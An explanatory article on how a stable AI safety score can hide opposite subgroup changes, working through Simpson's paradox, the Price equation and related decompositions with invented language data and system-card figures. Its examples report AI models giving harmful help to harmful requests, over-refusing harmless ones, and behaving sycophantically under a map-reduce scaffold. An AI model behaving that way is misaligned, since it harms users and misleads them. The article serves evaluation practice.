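# Simpson's paradox in AI safety scores: how subgroup changes cancel in a stable average, and how to report them

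## How a steady safety score can hide opposite changes

Companies that release large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually publish a system card with each one that reports how the model did in testing. Much of the safety part consists of single percentages, such as the share of dangerous requests that the model handled safely. Such a percentage, called a headline score, is an average, typically over a large set of prompts on many subjects and in several languages. The prompts can be grouped by language, category of harm, user population or the domain in which people deploy the model, and each group has its own rate.

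An average safety score can stay the same while the scores for its subgroups change. A new model may handle English requests better than its predecessor and Arabic requests worse, so that the two changes cancel. It may even do worse in every language and still get the same average, or a higher one, if a larger share of the requests are in the language it handles best. Statisticians call this last effect Simpson's paradox and have known about it since around 1900.

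### What the scores measure

The harmless response rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers without giving harmful help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports this rate for a test covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model), against 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Each figure pools up to 112 combinations of policy area and language, so it can't show where the models differ. Anthropic adds that most of the difference came from requests about illegal substances.

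A model could reach 100% on this measure by refusing everything, so developers pair it with the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate was 0% in the same setting.

Both rates depend on test prompts that somebody wrote or selected. Prevalence is how often a violation occurs in real or representative traffic, and OpenAI forecasts it before a release. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with the older GPT-5.5, had the new GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns. OpenAI also runs a test set built around cases its existing models handled badly. Error rates on that set do not represent average traffic, a caution OpenAI repeats in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

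The same arithmetic governs all of these numbers when they pool several groups. Let *w* stand for a group's share of the prompts or conversations (its weight) and *r* for the group's own rate. With three groups, the headline score is

H = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

where the shares add up to 1. The full set of shares is the mix. Nobody needs to calculate the score this way: counting all the safe answers and dividing by the number of prompts gives the same result. The weights are there whether or not anyone chose them.

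### An invented example in three languages

In this invented example, a model receives 70% of its harmful requests in English, 20% in Hindi and 10% in Arabic, and the developer's test set has the same shares. The old model responds harmlessly to 97.0% of the English requests, 92.0% of the Hindi requests and 86.0% of the Arabic requests, so its headline score is 67.9 + 18.4 + 8.6 = 94.9%. The developer then releases a new model, and the table shows two possible results.

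| Invented data | Old share | Old rate | Case A share | Case A rate | Case B share | Case B rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 97.0% | 70% | 97.8% | 80% | 96.6% |
| Hindi | 20% | 92.0% | 20% | 90.7% | 14% | 90.5% |
| Arabic | 10% | 86.0% | 10% | 83.0% | 6% | 82.5% |
| **Headline** | | **94.9%** | | **94.9%** | | **94.9%** |

In case A the mix stays the same. English gains 0.8 points, Hindi loses 1.3 and Arabic loses 3.0. The headline score weights each of these within-group changes by the group's share, so they contribute +0.56 for English, −0.26 for Hindi and −0.30 for Arabic, which add up to zero. Changes of opposite sign that add up to little or nothing are called offsetting changes. With these shares, one point in English counts as much as seven points in Arabic, so a modest gain for the majority can cancel a large loss for a minority.

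Out of 100,000 harmful requests, the old and new models each help with 5,100. But these failures drop from 2,100 to 1,540 in English, while they rise from 1,600 to 1,860 in Hindi and from 1,400 to 1,700 in Arabic.

In Case B, the score falls in every language, by 0.4 points in English, 1.5 in Hindi and 3.5 in Arabic. The overall score still holds steady, again at 5,100 failures in 100,000 requests, because English, where the model does best, has grown from 70% to 80% of requests. The Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology, separates this kind of change in the mix from changes inside the groups. The model now helps with 17.5% of harmful requests in Arabic, up from 14%. The number of Arabic failures falls from 1,400 to 1,050, but only because Arabic requests have dropped from 10,000 to 6,000.

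If the drops in case B are halved and its new mix is kept, the rates become 96.8% in English, 91.25% in Hindi and 84.25% in Arabic. All three are still below the old model's rates, but the headline score rises 0.37 points to 95.27%. This is a true Simpson's reversal, in which the aggregate moves in the opposite direction from every group. Someone who saw only the headline score would record the new model as an improvement.

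### Where the paradox comes from

Karl Pearson described the phenomenon in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903, but it is named after a later statistician, Edward Simpson. In *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, Simpson (1951) started from an example in a textbook by Maurice Kendall, in which two attributes are positively associated in one half of a population and negatively associated in the other, so that they look unrelated in the whole population. Case A has this pattern. Simpson then constructed what he called "a more curious case", which has the pattern of case B.

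In Simpson's example, 4 of 7 untreated men survive (57%), compared with 8 of 13 treated men (62%). Among women, 2 of 5 untreated patients survive (40%), compared with 12 of 27 treated patients (44%). Treated patients survive more often in both sexes. Combined, 6 of 12 untreated patients and 20 of 40 treated patients survive, which is 50% in each group. The treated patients are mostly women, who in this example survive less often than men with or without the treatment, and this lowers the overall survival rate of the treated group.

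Simpson also used the same numbers as counts of red and black playing cards, some of which a baby had dirtied. In that case, he thought the combined table gave the sensible answer. Whether to trust the groups or the total therefore depends on where the numbers came from.

Some definitions of Simpson's paradox are broader than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) applies the term to any association that appears, disappears or reverses when the population is split into groups, which includes both Simpson's patients and case B. A strict reversal requires the total to move in the opposite direction from the groups, as it does when the drops in case B are half as large.

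The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* reports that the six largest departments together admitted 45% of the men who applied and 30% of the women. Within individual departments, the gap mostly disappears. Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six, including one that admitted 82% of women and 62% of men. Men did better in the other two, so Berkeley is a looser example of Simpson's paradox than its reputation suggests. The two departments that were easiest to get into drew about half of the male applicants but only 7% of the female ones. If both sexes had applied to the departments in the same proportions, with the same admission rates, the overall gap would have reversed, with 39% of the men and 43% of the women admitted.

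A change over time is a closer parallel to a comparison of two models. Between 1992 and 2002, the average verbal score on the SAT, the American college admission test, fell by 7 to 12 points in every band of high-school grades, while the overall average rose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this to grade inflation. Schools gave more high grades, so the best students in each band moved up to the next, which lowered the average of the band they left. The share of students with some kind of A rose from 31% to 41%.

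People find this hard to see. When researchers asked university students whether a pattern that holds in each of two groups must also hold when the groups are combined, only 12% correctly said no.

### Why fixed shares rule out a reversal

Case A and case B differ in one respect that settles what can go wrong. When the old and the new model have the same shares, the change in the headline is

H′ − H = w₁(r₁′ − r₁) + w₂(r₂′ − r₂) + w₃(r₃′ − r₃)

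where the primes mark the new model. No share is negative. If every language gets worse, every bracket is below zero, and so is the sum: the headline has to fall. Case B's rates show this at once. At the old shares of 70%, 20% and 10% they give a headline of 93.97%, a drop of 0.93 points, where the new mix gave no drop at all.

When the brackets have different signs, the formula implies only that the change in the headline lies between the worst and the best within-group changes. In case A that range runs from −3.0 to +0.8, which includes zero. So a fixed mix protects against a reversal but not against offsetting changes.

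Medical researchers use the same fact when they put the same ratio of men to women in the treated and untreated arms of a trial. A safety team can keep its subgroup proportions equal by running both models on the same prompts. Comparisons across system cards are less reliable. OpenAI cautions that its datasets, graders and policies change over time, and that readers generally should not treat scores from earlier cards as directly comparable with the newest ones.

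The guarantee about size also depends on subtracting one rate from another. Some researchers instead take the ratio of two odds, where the odds of a safe answer are the safe answers divided by the unsafe ones. Pooling can change this ratio even when it is the same in every group and the proportions are equal throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an example from the epidemiologist Sander Greenland in which the pooled odds ratio is half the ratio in each group.

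A reversal requires a shift in the mix, but the groups' rates must also differ by more than a trivial amount. Any headline score lies between the lowest and highest group rates, so if the new model's best language were worse than the old model's worst, no change in the traffic mix could make the new headline score higher. In the invented example, English and Arabic start 11 points apart and no language moves by more than 3.5 points, so a shift in traffic can outweigh the changes within each language.

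In simulations by Pavlides and Perlman, reversals occurred in no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables. That rate may not apply to real traffic, which isn't randomly generated, and anyone who can split the data in dozens of ways has many chances to find a reversal.

### Gaps, offsets and reversals

A constant gap is easy to mistake for either of these changes. The old model in the example already serves Arabic speakers much worse than English speakers, which can't be seen from the 94.9%. If the next model had the same three rates, nothing would have changed, but the gap would still be there. Reporting a single model's results separately for each group, known as disaggregated evaluation, is enough to find the gap. Anthropic's developer page *Multilingual support* reports capability, rather than safety, this way. Yoruba scores below Swahili, Hindi, Arabic and German in all four columns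 of results, and in the weakest column it scores 87.0%, compared with 97.4% for German.

Changes in group rates can offset each other even when the groups start at the same rate. If all three languages in the invented example had started at 94.9%, English could still have risen while Arabic fell, leaving the overall score unchanged. Detecting this requires the group rates for both models. A reversal requires both a gap between group rates and a shift in the mix of groups, so diagnosing one requires each group's share as well as its rate for both models.

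The GPT-5.6 card contains a mild real example of opposite changes under a steady average. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content on average as GPT-5.5, but the forecast for disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, while the forecast for disallowed responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Both simulations replayed past GPT-5.5 conversations, so a shift in what users ask for probably doesn't explain the changes. The groups here are kinds of violation, each counted over all the traffic, and the rounded changes do not cancel exactly. OpenAI also used a lenient statistical test that would flag up to one in ten comparisons where nothing had changed, and did not correct for testing several categories at once. It published both changes next to the average and judged that the increase in sexual content did not materially alter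 the model's overall risk.

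## Splitting a score change into its parts

The headline score stays at 94.9% in both case A and case B, but for different reasons. Anyone with the shares and rates for both models can use the Price equation to calculate how much each reason contributes. George Price published the equation in 1970 as a way to divide any change in a population's average into a part due to natural selection and a part due to everything else. Demographers and economists found almost the same division, and every version can be derived in a few lines of school algebra.

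### Deriving the Price equation

In biologists' notation, q is a group's share of the requests and z is its rate. The letter w, which was the share in the headline score formula, now means the group's relative growth, which is its new share divided by its old one (q′/q). Primes still mark the new model, Δ means a change, and Σ means a sum over all groups.

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, starts from the plain difference between two averages:

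ΔH = Σ q′z′ − Σ qz

The next step is to add and subtract Σ q′z, the score that the old rates would give at the new shares. Regrouping then gives two sums:

ΔH = Σ (Δq)z + Σ q′(Δz)

The first sum is the mix effect, where only the shares change and every rate keeps its old value. In the second sum, only the rates change, and the shares have their new values.

Price wrote the two sums in the language of statistics. Because q′ = wq, a group's change in share is q(w − 1). The average of w at the old shares is always 1, since the new shares add up to 1, so w − 1 measures how much faster or slower than average a group grew. The changes in share add up to zero, which means that subtracting H from every rate leaves the first sum as it was. That sum is therefore the average of (w − 1)(z − H), which statisticians call the covariance of growth and rate. It is positive when groups with high rates tend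 to grow and negative when they tend to shrink. The second sum is the average of wΔz. With E for an average at the old shares, the result is the Price equation:

ΔH = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The table works it out for case B. The last column of each half adds up to one term of the equation.

| Invented data, case B | Growth w | Old rate minus headline | Part of mix effect | Change in rate | New share × change in rate |
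|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.14 | +2.1 | +0.210 | −0.4 | −0.32 |
| Hindi | 0.70 | −2.9 | +0.174 | −1.5 | −0.21 |
| Arabic | 0.60 | −8.9 | +0.356 | −3.5 | −0.21 |
| **Sum** | | | **+0.74** | | **−0.74** |

English scored above the average and its share of requests grew, while Hindi and Arabic scored below it and their shares shrank, so all three shifts raise the headline score. Nearly half of the mix effect comes from the fall in Arabic's share. Halving the score drop in each language produced the Simpson's reversal because it leaves the mix effect at +0.74 but cuts the within-language effect to −0.37, so the headline score rises.

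A positive covariance does not explain why the shares moved. LaGatta (2022) points out in *The Mathematics of Evolution* that a high value of a trait might cause growth, growth might cause the high value, or a third factor might cause both. In case B, the mix effect is +0.74 whether Arabic speakers left because the model served them badly or a new product for American schools brought in many more English requests.

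Shares also leave out volume. If total traffic in case B doubled from 100,000 harmful requests to 200,000, w for Arabic would still be 0.6, but Arabic requests would rise from 10,000 to 12,000 and the failures among them from 1,400 to 2,100.

Groups that appear for the first time need separate treatment, because their old share is zero and q′/q is undefined. Price's equation applies only if every member of the later population descends from someone in the earlier one. Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith relaxed this requirement in 2009, and Frank gives a simplified form of their result. If a fraction p of the new population has no ancestor in the old one, the usual two terms are multiplied by 1 − p, and the newcomers add p times the gap between their average and the old average. Suppose Swahili enters the invented example with 5% of requests and a rate of 80%, while the other languages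 keep their rates and relative shares. The headline score falls by 0.05 × 14.9, or about 0.75 points, although the model has got no worse in any of the other languages.

### Why the split depends on the reference shares

Under the Price equation, the within-group part of case B is −0.74. Weighted by the old shares, the same three drops come to −0.93. Both are correct, and the reason is easiest to see from the four possible scores for two models and two mixes.

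| Invented data, case B | Old mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's rates | 94.90% | 95.64% |
| New model's rates | 93.97% | 94.90% |

Case B goes from the top left to the bottom right. The Price equation takes the route through the top right, where the traffic changes first (+0.74) and the model second (−0.74). On the route through the bottom left, the model changes first (−0.93) and the traffic second (+0.93). The effect of changing the model is therefore −0.93 on the old traffic and −0.74 on the new traffic. *The Price equation program* (Frank, 2018) explains why a choice of order is unavoidable. When both factors of a product change by a finite amount, a two-part split has to take one factor's value from the later population.

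Biologists have disagreed about which factor that should be. Frank also derives the version with old shares, Cov(w, z′) + E(Δz), and reports that the philosopher Samir Okasha strongly favours it because it confines growth to the first term. Frank finds both versions useful, but describes a population in which the old shares would mislead. Most individuals pass on a trait unchanged. A few very sick ones would pass on an altered version, but they never reproduce. Because the old shares include the sick, E(Δz) includes a change in transmission that appears in no descendant.

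For safety scores, weighting by the new shares can mislead in the opposite way. If every Arabic speaker stopped using the product, Arabic's new share would be zero, and the within-group term would omit even a steep decline in the model's Arabic safety.

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa avoided picking a route in *Components of a Difference Between Two Rates* (1955). Her midpoint version weights each change in share by the average of the old and new rates, and each change in rate by the average of the old and new shares:

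ΔH = Σ Δq(z + z′)/2 + Σ Δz(q + q′)/2

For case B this gives +0.835 for the mix and −0.835 within groups, halfway between the results of the two routes. Swapping the old and new models changes only the signs, which helps when neither is an obvious baseline. The disadvantage is that the weights (75% English, 17% Hindi and 8% Arabic) don't match the traffic either model received.

A three-part version weights the rate changes by the old shares and the share changes by the old rates, then reports the remainder as an interaction. Case B then splits into −0.93 within groups, +0.74 for the mix and +0.19 for the interaction, Σ ΔqΔz. The interaction is positive because Hindi and Arabic, which had the largest drops in rate, also lost share, so those drops applied to fewer requests. English gained share while its rate fell, which contributes −0.04 to the interaction.

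The choice of shares hardly matters when changes are small. If every share and rate in case B moved a tenth as far, the mix and within-group parts would shrink tenfold and the interaction a hundredfold, to 0.0019 points. With shifts as large as those in case B, two analysts could correctly report −0.74 and −0.93 for the same model, so readers need to know which shares were used to interpret either figure.

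### The same split in economics

In *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, Frank (2026) argues that several well-known methods are the same mathematics under different names. Each applies the product rule, which splits the change in a product into a part for each factor. Frank's examples include the Price equation, Kitagawa's decomposition of death rates and the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which economists developed in the 1970s to study wage discrimination.

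The Oaxaca-Blinder method begins with a regression, a formula that predicts income from characteristics such as education. Suppose that one group of workers earns more than another and also has more schooling. The first part of the decomposition values the difference in schooling at the rate at which schooling pays off in the first group. The second part takes the other group's schooling as given and measures how much less, or more, it pays off there. With x̄ for the average characteristics and b for the regression coefficients, which measure the payoffs, the gap in average income is

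b·Δx̄ + x̄′·Δb

where the dot means multiplying item by item and adding up.

To apply this formula to languages, give each request three yes-or-no characteristics for whether it is in English, Hindi or Arabic. The average of each characteristic is that language's share of requests, and its coefficient is that language's rate. The first part of the formula is then the mix effect and the second is the within-group part, exactly as in the Price equation. Frank matches Kitagawa's method to the formula in the same way, using the fraction of people at each age as the averages and the death rate at each age as the coefficients.

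Researchers in different fields focus on different parts. Ronald Fisher, whose 1930 theorem on natural selection has the same form, wanted the first part, the effect of changing gene frequencies. Economists often want the second, because a difference in pay that schooling doesn't explain may point to discrimination. Demographers use both. A developer who wants to know whether a new model behaves worse than the old one needs the second part.

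Frank insists that the algebra only describes a change. A causal reading also needs a what-if comparison that assumes something would have stayed the same. Calling −0.93 the effect of the new model in case B assumes that its rate in each language would have been the same if the old traffic had continued. That could easily be false, because people who start using a product after a school launch may ask for different things in English than earlier users did. Economists have studied for decades how to choose the reference group, how much the result depends on the chosen characteristics, and when a decomposition supports a causal conclusion. In Frank's view, those lessons apply to every other version of the decomposition.

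### Changes inside a group

Leaving a characteristic out of the breakdown can hide a change completely. In another invented case, English and Hindi do not change, and Arabic keeps its 10% share and its rate of 86.0%, so a table by language would show no change. But the Arabic requests are of two kinds.

| Invented data, Arabic only | Old share | Old rate | New share | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
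| Self-harm | 50% | 80% | 25% | 74% |
| Other | 50% | 92% | 75% | 90% |
| **All Arabic** | | **86.0%** | | **86.0%** |

The model now gives harmful help with 26% of Arabic self-harm requests, up from 20%, and it has also got worse on other Arabic requests. The Arabic average has not changed because self-harm requests, which the model handles less well, have fallen from half to a quarter of Arabic traffic. The Price equation, applied to Arabic alone, gives a mix effect of +3.0 points and a within-group effect of −3.0 points.

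Price had already worked out how to combine the two levels in 1972. The second term of the equation contains the change in each group's average, and that average changes by the same rule as the whole population's, so the equation can go inside itself. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, sets out the substitution. With capital letters for languages and small letters for topics within a language, and with each topic's growth measured against its own language, it reads

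ΔH = Cov(W, Z) + E(W[Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)])

The first term is the mix effect between languages. For each language, the square brackets contain the mix effect between its topics and the changes within those topics. In the example, the first term is zero and the brackets for Arabic contain +3.0 and −3.0. Arabic has a weight of 10%, so they add +0.30 and −0.30 to the headline change. The same substitution can be repeated for groups within topics, and for as many further levels as the data allow.

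Splitting groups further can also show that a drop did not come from a change in the model's behavior. Arabic falls from 86.0% to 82.5% in case B, and a table by language counts the whole drop as a within-group change. But if self-harm requests had grown from 50% to about 79% of the Arabic traffic, while self-harm stayed at 80% and the other topic at 92%, Arabic would have fallen to 82.5% without any change in how the model handles either topic. The within-group term is a remainder that includes whatever the chosen groups don't separate. Frank says much the same of the biological version, where the second term covers every force that the first leaves out, including lightning strikes and new sources of food.

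### Cooperators that decline in every group

Biologists use the two-level equation to study how cooperation survives. Cooperators, who help others to their own detriment, tend to reproduce more slowly than the selfish neighbours who benefit. But groups with many cooperators may grow faster than groups with few.

*How to Measure Group Selection in Real-world Populations* (Powers, Heys and Watson, 2012) illustrates this with two hypothetical groups. Group A goes from 2 cooperators and 4 selfish members to 4 cooperators and 9 selfish members, so its proportion of cooperators falls from 33% to 31%. Group B goes from 4 cooperators and 2 selfish members to 16 cooperators and 10 selfish members, so its proportion falls from 67% to 62%. The combined population goes from 6 of each kind to 20 cooperators and 19 selfish members, so the overall proportion of cooperators rises from 50% to 51% even though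 it fell in both groups.

The Price equation splits the rise of 1.3 points into +5.6 points from the faster growth of group B and −4.3 points from the declines inside the groups. No individual changes type in this example, so the declines also come from selection, because the selfish members of each group multiply faster than its cooperators. Selection within groups therefore works against cooperation, even though selection between groups favours it. If group B had ended with 13 cooperators and 8 selfish members, the two parts would have cancelled at +3.9 and −3.9 points, and the total would have been 17 of each type, exactly 50%.

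Powers and colleagues also compute an average that counts both groups equally. It falls from 50% to 46.5% while the overall proportion rises, and they propose using such a divergence as a sign of group selection in natural populations such as bacterial films. These films rarely have clear group boundaries, so the researchers propose dividing the space into regions of equal size and averaging the proportions in them. They warn against weighting the regions by how crowded they are, because the average would then equal the overall proportion and hide the local declines. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson had called this mistake the averaging fallacy. A headline score weights its groups in the same way, by the number of requests in each.

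The comparison with safety scores is limited because cooperators in the biological model cause their group to grow, while in the invented language example, the model's greater safety in English does not cause English traffic to grow.

### What it means for selection effects to average out

A selection effect is a covariance between growth and rate, either across languages or across the topics within one language. The change in the headline score is the sum of these covariances, each multiplied by its weight, and the changes in the rates. Positive and negative selection effects can therefore cancel. For instance, the shift towards easier topics within Arabic adds 0.30 points to the headline score. A shift towards harder topics within English that lowered the English score by 0.43 points would cancel this gain.

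A single covariance can be zero even when shares change a great deal. Suppose English gained 6 percentage points of traffic, Arabic gained 5 and Hindi lost 11. At the old rates of 97% for English, 86% for Arabic and 92% for Hindi, the mix effect would be exactly zero, because the average of the English and Arabic rates, weighted by their gains, is also 92%. Frank notes that infinitely many combinations of share changes and values produce any given total.

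Effects that cancel in the average are still real and can still harm the people in the groups. They also have no tendency to cancel. Random errors average out as a sample grows, but testing a million more prompts would only measure an offset between English and Arabic more exactly, without shrinking it. Entries that cancel in one release may all have the same sign in the next.

In traffic data, "selection" means only that shares and rates moved together in a certain pattern. It doesn't imply that anyone did the selecting, since a holiday in one country could produce the same pattern.

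### Gross and net change

Both terms of the Price equation are zero in case A, even though the rates changed. The covariance is zero because the mix stays the same, so w is 1 for every language. The second term is zero because the gain in English cancels the losses in Hindi and Arabic. The equation separates changes in the mix from changes in the rates, but it combines all the groups' rate changes into one term.

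Net change is the sum of the within-group changes, each weighted by its group's share. Gross change is the same sum with the absolute value of each change. In case A, net change is +0.56 − 0.26 − 0.30 = 0, and gross change is 0.56 + 0.26 + 0.30 = 1.12 points. This means the languages' rates moved up or down by an average of 1.12 points, weighted by each language's share of harmful requests.

Every row of the next table uses the old shares. The last two rows describe the same data, first by language and then with Arabic divided into its two topics.

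| Invented data | Headline change | Mix effect | Interaction | Net change | Gross change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Case B | 0 | +0.74 | +0.19 | −0.93 | 0.93 |
| Arabic topics hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arabic topics shown | 0 | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.40 | 0.40 |

Gross change is always at least as large as the absolute value of net change, and the two are equal when every group moves in the same direction, as in case B. A large gap between them means that gains in some groups are cancelling losses in others. The third row has no gross change, and so no gap, because the gains and losses cancel within the Arabic group.

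Gross change counts improvements and declines alike, so it doesn't show whether a model got better or worse. Three languages that all improved would also produce a large figure. Small groups contribute little to the total. In case A, the 3-point loss in Arabic accounts for only 0.30 of the 1.12. Random error also raises gross change, because chance changes can't cancel once their signs are removed, so two test runs of an identical model would usually show a gross change above zero.

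### The charge of tautology

The Price equation is true of any two populations whose members can be matched up, and some biologists criticize it for this. In *SuperCooperators* (2011), Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield called it "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology" and complained that people who use it can come to believe they have modeled a system when they have only rewritten their data. In 2012, Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that a team should always score one goal more than its opponent, which is always correct but doesn't help anyone win.

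Frank accepts the label, and says he was probably the first to use it, in 1995. He says the equation can't solve any problem that other methods can't. But he argues that much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in another form, and that some forms make hidden relations visible. The analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, also only divides a total into parts. Frank credits the two-level form of the equation with clarifying the study of group selection in the 1970s, when the subject was badly confused, though other methods could have produced the same results.

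A related complaint is that the equation can't by itself project change over several generations. It gives the change from one generation to the next, but the change after that depends on new growth rates and new changes in the trait, which the first step does not supply. Frank replies that any method would need the same extra information. Van Veelen and colleagues agree that an identity can't be faulted for failing to predict, and would rather see biologists build models that do. Okasha and Otsuka (2020), in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, also hold that the equation and a model serve different purposes, and they attribute some of the confusion about the equation's causal meaning to conflating the two.

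Price meant the equation mainly for general reasoning "rather than for numerical calculation". Splitting a safety score is a numerical calculation, and the charge of tautology matters little there because the split is meant to describe a past change, not predict a future one. The parts have to add up to the reported change, apart from rounding, and if they don't, somebody has entered a wrong share or rate. A correct total is no evidence that the rates are accurate or the groups well chosen, since the equation also balances for invented numbers.

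The split also can't forecast the next release's score. A developer who knows that case B consists of +0.74 and −0.74 still has to make assumptions about future traffic and how the next model will behave in each language. The entries for case B refute the claim that the headline score stayed flat because the model's rates did not change, but they don't show why the Arabic rate fell. To find that out, someone would have to look at the requests and at how the developer trained the model.

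## Choosing the groups to compare

The parts of a score change add up to the total for any set of groups, including a set that hides the worst result. In case A of the invented example, English gained 0.8 points, Hindi lost 1.3 and Arabic lost 3.0. If the developer had counted English and Arabic together, perhaps because one team looks after both, the combined group would have 80% of the requests and its rate would rise by about 0.3 points, because the English gain outweighs the Arabic loss. A reader would see a slight improvement in the combined group, a decline in Hindi and a gross change of 0.52 points instead of 1.12, but not the steep loss in Arabic.

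Choosing groups after seeing the results is unreliable, because with enough prompts almost any pattern will appear under some grouping. A developer can avoid this by writing down the groups, with a reason for each, before running the new model.

### What makes a usable group

Evaluators should usually choose a group because a decline in its score would harm somebody or call for a different fix. Language, harm category, users' age, and the product and line of work in which people use the model all qualify.

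Within one split, every prompt has to belong to exactly one group, or the shares won't add up to 1. Developers therefore need a rule for messages that mix Hindi and English, and an "other" group, with its own published rate, for prompts that fit nowhere else. They also need to group both models' prompts by the same rule. If a developer switches to a better language detector between releases, the new detector will reclassify some requests from English to Hindi, and the split will show a mix effect even if users' requests haven't changed.

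It also helps if group membership is fixed before the model replies. "Harm category" can mean the topic of the request or the kind of violation in the answer. Only request topics have shares of requests that can go into the headline formula. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol count violations in answers, so their categories have no such shares. Groups whose membership the system can change, such as users who stay after a bad answer, need more care.

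Grouping results by age is harder than grouping them by language, because test prompts don't come from real users. A developer can write prompts in which someone mentions being 14, or it can look at real conversations from accounts that belong to teenagers. Written prompts test how the model responds to a stated age, while real conversations also cover teenagers who never mention theirs. Bias tests have a similar problem, because their groups are often the people described in a prompt rather than the people typing it.

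A product surface is where people use the model, such as a chat app, a phone assistant or another company's software. A deployment domain is what they use it for, such as schoolwork or medical advice. The same request can get different answers across surfaces and domains because the system prompt and tools differ.

Intersections, such as Arabic requests about self-harm, quickly become too small to measure. Anthropic's test already has 112 combinations of policy area and language, and adding three age bands and four products would make 1,344. In the invented example, half of the Arabic requests concerned self-harm. If 8% of those came from minors, that group would be 0.4% of the total, or 40 prompts in a test of 10,000. At a pass rate of 80%, it would have eight failures, and one more would lower the rate by 2.5 points. Picking a few intersections for a stated reason and writing extra prompts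 for them is more useful. The test set doesn't need to have the same proportions as the traffic, as long as the developer weights the results by traffic share afterwards.

### Gains and losses question by question

The smallest possible group is a single test item. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared the OpenAI models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol item by item. They used 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 prompts that test whether a model follows instructions exactly. Each model answered all 900 items 50 times, because a model can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next.

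An item counted as reliably better or worse if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels to see how often items would meet both conditions by chance, they found almost no false changes.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
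| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

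All nine comparisons had both gains and losses. In the six where the average rose, scores got reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the items. The 8.3% is from the instruction test, where GPT-5.5 improved on 34 prompts and declined on 25, while the average rose 1.9 points.

These are capability tests, not safety tests. Xu and Wu also picked them from eleven candidates because the models often passed an item on some attempts and failed it on others, which leaves more room for change than on a test the models nearly always pass. On a safety test with an average of 95%, fewer items would probably change, so the percentages in the table shouldn't be applied to it. Item results also don't identify who is affected, and the 25 prompts that got worse may share no trait that would make them a group.

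### Two groupings of the same questions

Xu and Wu also report the knowledge questions by difficulty and by academic discipline. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose in all three difficulty bands, by 5.3 points on easy questions, 0.9 on medium ones and 1.0 on hard ones. With this grouping, no declines offset the gains, so the gross change equals the net change of 2.3 points.

When the same answers are grouped by discipline, scores rose by 3.8 points in engineering and 19.1 in history, but fell by 3.2 in medicine and 27.5 in military science. Weighting each discipline by its number of questions gives a gross change of 3.5 points. Someone who checked only difficulty would have missed these declines, because no difficulty group got worse.

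Military science had four questions, so its figure is weak evidence about the subject. Medicine had 57, still a small sample, and its accuracy rose by 6.2 points in the next upgrade.

Splitting groups further can raise gross change or leave it as it was, but can't lower it, provided that the shares stay fixed. If a group with share w consists of two smaller groups, then

w|Δz| = |w₁Δz₁ + w₂Δz₂| ≤ w₁|Δz₁| + w₂|Δz₂|

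The two sides are equal when the smaller groups move in the same direction or one of them doesn't move. Otherwise, the split reveals changes that offset each other within the larger group. Any group of more than one prompt could contain such changes, as Arabic did in the invented case with two topics. Developers can reasonably stop splitting when another split wouldn't change what they do, or when the groups are too small to measure.

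### Splits by model and by product

Groups can also be different models when the claim is about something that several models share. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* makes this argument about scaffolds, which are programs that run a model in several steps or give it tools.

The tests in this 2026 post covered six models and four safety benchmarks, with each model used directly and through three scaffolds. One benchmark measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. All three scaffolds improved the average by 2.1 to 2.5 points. One of them, called map-reduce, breaks a request into sub-questions, has the model answer each separately and combines the answers. Under map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and rose 18.8 points for Llama 4, from 11.0% to 29.8%. Together, these changes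 add only 0.3 points to an average that counts the six models equally.

A company that offers the same scaffold with a choice of models would need to split its results by model. The same finding gives the developer of a single model a reason to split by product, since the developer can't assume that a scaffold affects its model the same way it affects the average model.

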